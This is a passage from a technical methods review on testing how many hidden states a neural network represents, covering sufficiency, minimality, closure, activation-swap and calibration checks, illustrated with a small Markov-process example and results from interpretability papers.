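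State M passes this test for the next symbol but fails it for the next two. If the next symbol is a 1, the probability that the one after it is also a 1 is 1/2 from A, 0 from B and 1/3 from M. A vector that distinguishes A from B therefore saves an average of 0.13 bits in predicting two symbols from M.

The test should look further ahead than the recovered count suggests. Wieczyński proves that for any two states in an ε-machine with r states, some future of at most r − 1 symbols separates them. This process has three states, so two symbols are enough. But an analyst who has found only two states would set r = 2, test one symbol, and wrongly confirm the count.

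A network that tracks beliefs about the hidden state of Mess3 will fail this test for any finite number of states, so the analyst can report how many bits are lost at each number of states.

### Minimality

Giving every history its own state would pass the first test, so the analyst next looks for unnecessary states by merging each pair in turn and measuring how much worse the labels then predict the future. Suppose a method has split state A in two, according to whether the symbol before the last 0 was a 0 or a 1. Merging the halves does not make the predictions worse, because the same futures follow both.

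In a finite sample, the loss from merging two states will rarely be exactly zero. Splitting one state at random and merging the halves again shows how large a loss noise alone can produce.

The comparison must be between the states' futures, not between the labels of their next states. In the earlier parity example, requiring matching labels would have kept all four regions instead of two.

### Closure

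The current label and the next symbol should also determine, or nearly determine, the next label. State M clearly fails this test, because a 1 leads from M back to M two thirds of the time and to C one third of the time. Without this property, called unifilarity, correct next-symbol predictions do not guarantee correct predictions of whole future sequences.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this requirement for systems with a detailed and a coarse description. It groups detailed histories by the coarse futures they predict, then compares these groups with those obtained from coarse histories alone. The coarse description is self-contained if the details add no distinctions that help predict its future. For a network, the activations are the detailed description and the labels are the coarse one.

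A simpler check is whether the previous label helps to predict the next one when the current label is already known. In the example, the chance of moving from M to C is 1/6 on average but zero if the label before M was C. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* applied this check to small transformers trained on four-state HMMs, after grouping their activations into four clusters. When the tokens revealed the HMM's state well, knowing the current label improved predictions of the next label by 0.104 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Also knowing the previous label improved them by another 0.011 nats, so the four clusters were close to a closed set of states but not exactly one.

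The analyst can also compare transitions over two steps with the square of the one-step transition matrix. Researchers who model the changing shapes of molecules use this Chapman–Kolmogorov test to validate their models, as Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, explain. For the merged model it gives:

| Transition | One step | Two steps, from the squared matrix | Two steps, observed |
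|---|---|---|---|
| M to M | 5/6 | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| M to C | 1/6 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| C to M | 1 | 0.833 | 1 |
| C to C | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |

The error in the last row is the easiest to detect. The merged model predicts a return to C after two steps one time in six, but this never happens. If the model were right, the chance of no such return in 20 independent trials would be under 3%. The three-state model's predictions are exactly right.

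A related check uses the matrix's eigenvalues λ. *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) explains that in a true Markov chain the timescale

t = −τ / ln|λ|

is the same for every number of steps τ. For the merged model, the eigenvalue other than 1 is −1/6 over one step and also over two, so the timescale doubles from 0.56 to 1.12 steps. Constant timescales are encouraging, but *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) warns that they are not a strict test and that the Chapman–Kolmogorov test is still necessary.

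These comparisons need error bars, especially with many states. A model with 100 states has 10,000 possible transitions, so 100,000 steps give an average of only ten observations per transition. At the other extreme, a model with a single state passes every closure test, so sufficiency has to be tested before closure.

In a transformer, closure can also fail because the chosen layer lacks information that the network uses later, so the analyst should repeat the test on the combined activations of several layers.

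### Why accurate prediction can leave states merged

*Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can predict its targets perfectly while confusing different states. The paper defines a state as a system's complete set of responses to a list of possible measurements, or queries. An encoder turns some of these responses into a learned state, which a predictor uses to predict the responses to other queries, called targets.

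If the encoder merges two states by mapping them to the same learned state, the predictor must give the same answers for both. Worst-case error is lowest when each answer is halfway between the two true responses, so the smallest possible worst-case error is half the largest difference between merged states on any target. If merged states agree on all the targets, that error is zero.

To bound the damage, Zhang and colleagues define the query ambiguity ω(r). It is the largest difference, on any query, between two states whose target responses differ by at most r. They prove that

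prediction error ≤ recovery error ≤ ω(2 × prediction error)

where each error is the smallest worst-case error that the encoder allows, and the recovery error measures how well one can reconstruct the full state.

In the coin example, if the queries are the probabilities of all future strings and the only target is the next symbol, the merged state M has zero prediction error. States A and B differ by 1/4 on the string 1, 1 and by no more on any other string, so ω(0) is 1/4. The recovery error is also 1/4, which is the theorem's upper bound. Adding the string 1, 1 to the targets makes the merger detectable, because any predictor that uses M then has an error of at least 1/8.

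The same theorem guarantees only approximate recovery when the prediction error is small. In one of their artificial systems, with responses between −1 and 1, a worst-case prediction error of about 0.009 guaranteed recovery only to within 0.23.

The choice of targets matters more than their number. For a family of states that Zhang and colleagues construct, one target chosen to suit a given encoder can be enough, whereas a fixed list that works for every encoder must be much longer. If the number of distinguishable states grows as the square of the resolution, halving the list's contribution to the recovery error takes about 16 times as many targets. An analyst should therefore choose targets that could separate the particular states in question rather than rely on a general list.

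This limit applies even to a network that predicts the next token correctly after every history, because a transformer's last layer only needs to keep what affects the next token. The network can merge states A and B in that layer and still distinguish them one symbol later.

Networks can also merge such states when they learn something new, as in the Othello experiments. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on random moves along a line of five positions. The three middle positions allow the same moves with the same probabilities, but it is legal to move left twice from the third position and not from the second. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on small data sets that gave each position a random output of 0 or 1. All five kinds tended to give more similar outputs to positions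 with the same legal moves than to other pairs. The transformer scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 means distinguishing positions perfectly, no better than an untrained copy, which scored 0.74. The other four kinds improved with training.

### Use

States can pass all these tests even if the network doesn't use them in its computation. To check whether it does, the analyst replaces the activation vector from one history with the vector from another and compares the resulting predictions with the state graph.

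In the example, replacing a vector from state A with one from C should immediately reduce the chance of a 1 from 1/2 to 0. Replacing it with one from B should change nothing at first, but if the next symbol is a 1, the chance of another 1 should then be 0 instead of 1/2. Swapping vectors between two histories in A should have no effect at either step.

The delayed effect is a reliable test only in a recurrent network. A transformer may recompute state A from earlier positions, so the absence of a delayed effect is weak evidence against the state graph.

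Dai and colleagues use swaps of three sizes. They replace the whole vector, replace only its leading principal components, or make the smallest change that switches their probe's output to the new belief. They score each swap by how often the most likely next token becomes the one the new belief implies, and by how closely the full distribution matches. If replacing the whole vector fails, the network is not using the information at that layer and position, however well the probe can decode it.

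A successful swap also needs a comparison, since one of Levinson's null groups steered text better than seven of the eight real candidates. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* replaced vectors with the average vector of a chosen state, and compared the results with those from using a wrong state's average. The table gives the divergence between the network's prediction and the correct one for the chosen state. A divergence of zero is a perfect match.

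| How well tokens reveal the state | No replacement | Chosen state's average | Wrong state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Poorly | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the last row, replacement nearly halves the error, but the final column shows that the test failed, because the wrong state works almost as well as the right one. An average vector may also be unlike anything the network normally produces, so the paper also reports the same test with real vectors from other sequences. A vector from a different state changed the prediction 27 times as much as one from the same state when tokens revealed the state well, but only three times as much when they revealed it poorly.

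Partial swaps can help distinguish separate states from graded beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, mixing two beliefs in different proportions produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network represents a graded belief. But an output layer can also produce intermediate predictions by blending the vectors of two separate states. Stronger evidence comes from feeding the network several more symbols and checking whether it still treats the mixture as intermediate or moves to one of the two states.

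### Stability

The count should stay the same when the analyst changes things unrelated to the process, such as the training seed, the clustering seed, the sample of sequences, and, within a reasonable range, settings like the tolerance. Resampling, like cross-validation, should use whole sequences. When retraining is too expensive, as it usually is for a large language model, the analyst can still vary everything else.

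The analyst should compare the labels that different runs give to the same histories, not just their state counts, because two runs can produce the same number of states but group the histories differently. For example, one run might merge A with B and another might merge B with C. Both would have two states, but every history in B, which accounts for 29% of positions, would be grouped differently.

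The recovered state count may not match across all layers, because the first and last may hold only part of the state. A more realistic expectation is that it stays the same across several neighboring layers.

The sample should include unusual sequences as well. The taxi network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks still completed 74% of routes validly when random legal turns replaced three quarters of its choices. The share fell to 51% when the replacements were the legal turns to which the network gave the lowest probability. A count based on typical routes would not reveal such weaknesses. For recurrent networks, the sample should also include strings longer than those in training because, as Kolen objected, nearby vectors may later move apart.

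If the count changes steadily with a setting, it measures the resolution of the analysis. Molecular modelers often accept this. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Gregory Bowman writes that many sound models exist for the same molecule. He sets the size of a state rather than the number of states, and typically uses thousands or tens of thousands of states to predict experiments and tens to interpret them. The contributors have worked on these models for up to two decades and still offer no consensus on how to choose the states. Someone who analyzes a network and finds no plateau can likewise report the number of states at each resolution.

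### Calibration on a planted process

The tests can reject a set of states, but they do not show how often the whole procedure gets the number right. To find out, the analyst trains a similar network on a process with a known number of states and runs the whole procedure on it. This network should match the real one as closely as possible in architecture, width, vocabulary and prediction quality. The analyst must choose the procedure's settings without using the known count, because the real network's count is unknown.

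*Markovian Circuit Tracing* shows how much the choice of process matters. Its HMMs all had the same four states and transitions and differed only in how well the tokens revealed the state. All the networks predicted almost as well as possible. The table shows the error in the recovered transition matrix, averaged over five training seeds.

| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
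|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the tokens revealed little about the hidden state, the method did no better than chance. When they revealed it clearly, the method worked, but it worked almost as well on an untrained network, whose activations already reflect the visible tokens. Only the middle row shows structure that clearly came from training. An analyst who planted a single easy process and skipped the untrained network would have greatly overestimated the method.

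Part of the difficulty is that the tokens don't fully reveal the current state. Even an ideal observer would identify it only 56% of the time in the easiest case and 38% in the hardest. The clusters' accuracy was 49% and 29% in those cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

This experiment tests whether the pipeline recovers the states but not whether it finds how many there are, because the clustering algorithm received the true number, four. To calibrate a count, the analyst has to withhold that number and plant several processes with different numbers of states. Suppose the pipeline reports four states in 20% of runs on three-state processes, 70% on four-state processes and 30% on five-state processes. If the three sizes were equally likely beforehand, a report of four states from the real network has only a 58% chance of being correct, and the analyst should include that percentage with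 the result.

With a large language model, an analyst may be able to supply the process through the prompt. Balcells and colleagues gave six language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then leveled off. Linear maps from the activations recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. Changing the beliefs in the activations also changed the predictions as expected. An analyst could run a counting method on these activations without training a new network.

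This calibration is limited because a model may store a process it infers from a prompt differently from one it learned in training. Balcells and colleagues also found that activations produced by one HMM's sequence could be used to recover the beliefs of a related HMM better than the true relation between the two sets of beliefs would allow. Activations can therefore fit a process other than the planted one well, so the analyst should also measure the fit to a wrong process. Natural-looking text with a planted variable is closer to ordinary training data, but using it requires training a network.

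### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Count | Method | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how symbol data could have arisen | Generator states | HMMs of several sizes, compared by cross-validation or a penalty | Extra states that compensate for a wrong emission family or a poor fit |
| Find what a predictor must remember about a symbol sequence | Recurrent causal states | CSSR, or a comparison of whole ε-machines | Too many states from noise or long histories, too few from short ones |
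| Describe a network's behavior without examining its activations | Classes of histories with matching predictions | L* for yes-or-no outputs, state splitting with a tolerance for probabilities | A count set by the tolerance or by the choice of continuations |
| Compare a network with a known task | True states that the network splits or merges | Compression and distinction tests | Missed errors if the test covers only the next token |
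| Extract an automaton from a recurrent network | Clusters that remain after minimization | Clustering or state merging, followed by the closure test | A finite graph for a network that has no finite set of states |
| Measure how a network represents uncertainty | Dimensions of the belief geometry | Principal components, with a fit to known beliefs where possible | Counting directions unrelated to the process, or taking dimensions for states |
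| Search a language model for unknown variables | Corners of each candidate simplex | Groups of sparse-autoencoder features, with null groups | Mistaking features for separate contexts for a belief |
| Describe phases of a language model's reasoning | Regimes | Switching dynamical system | Cutting one smooth process into several regimes |
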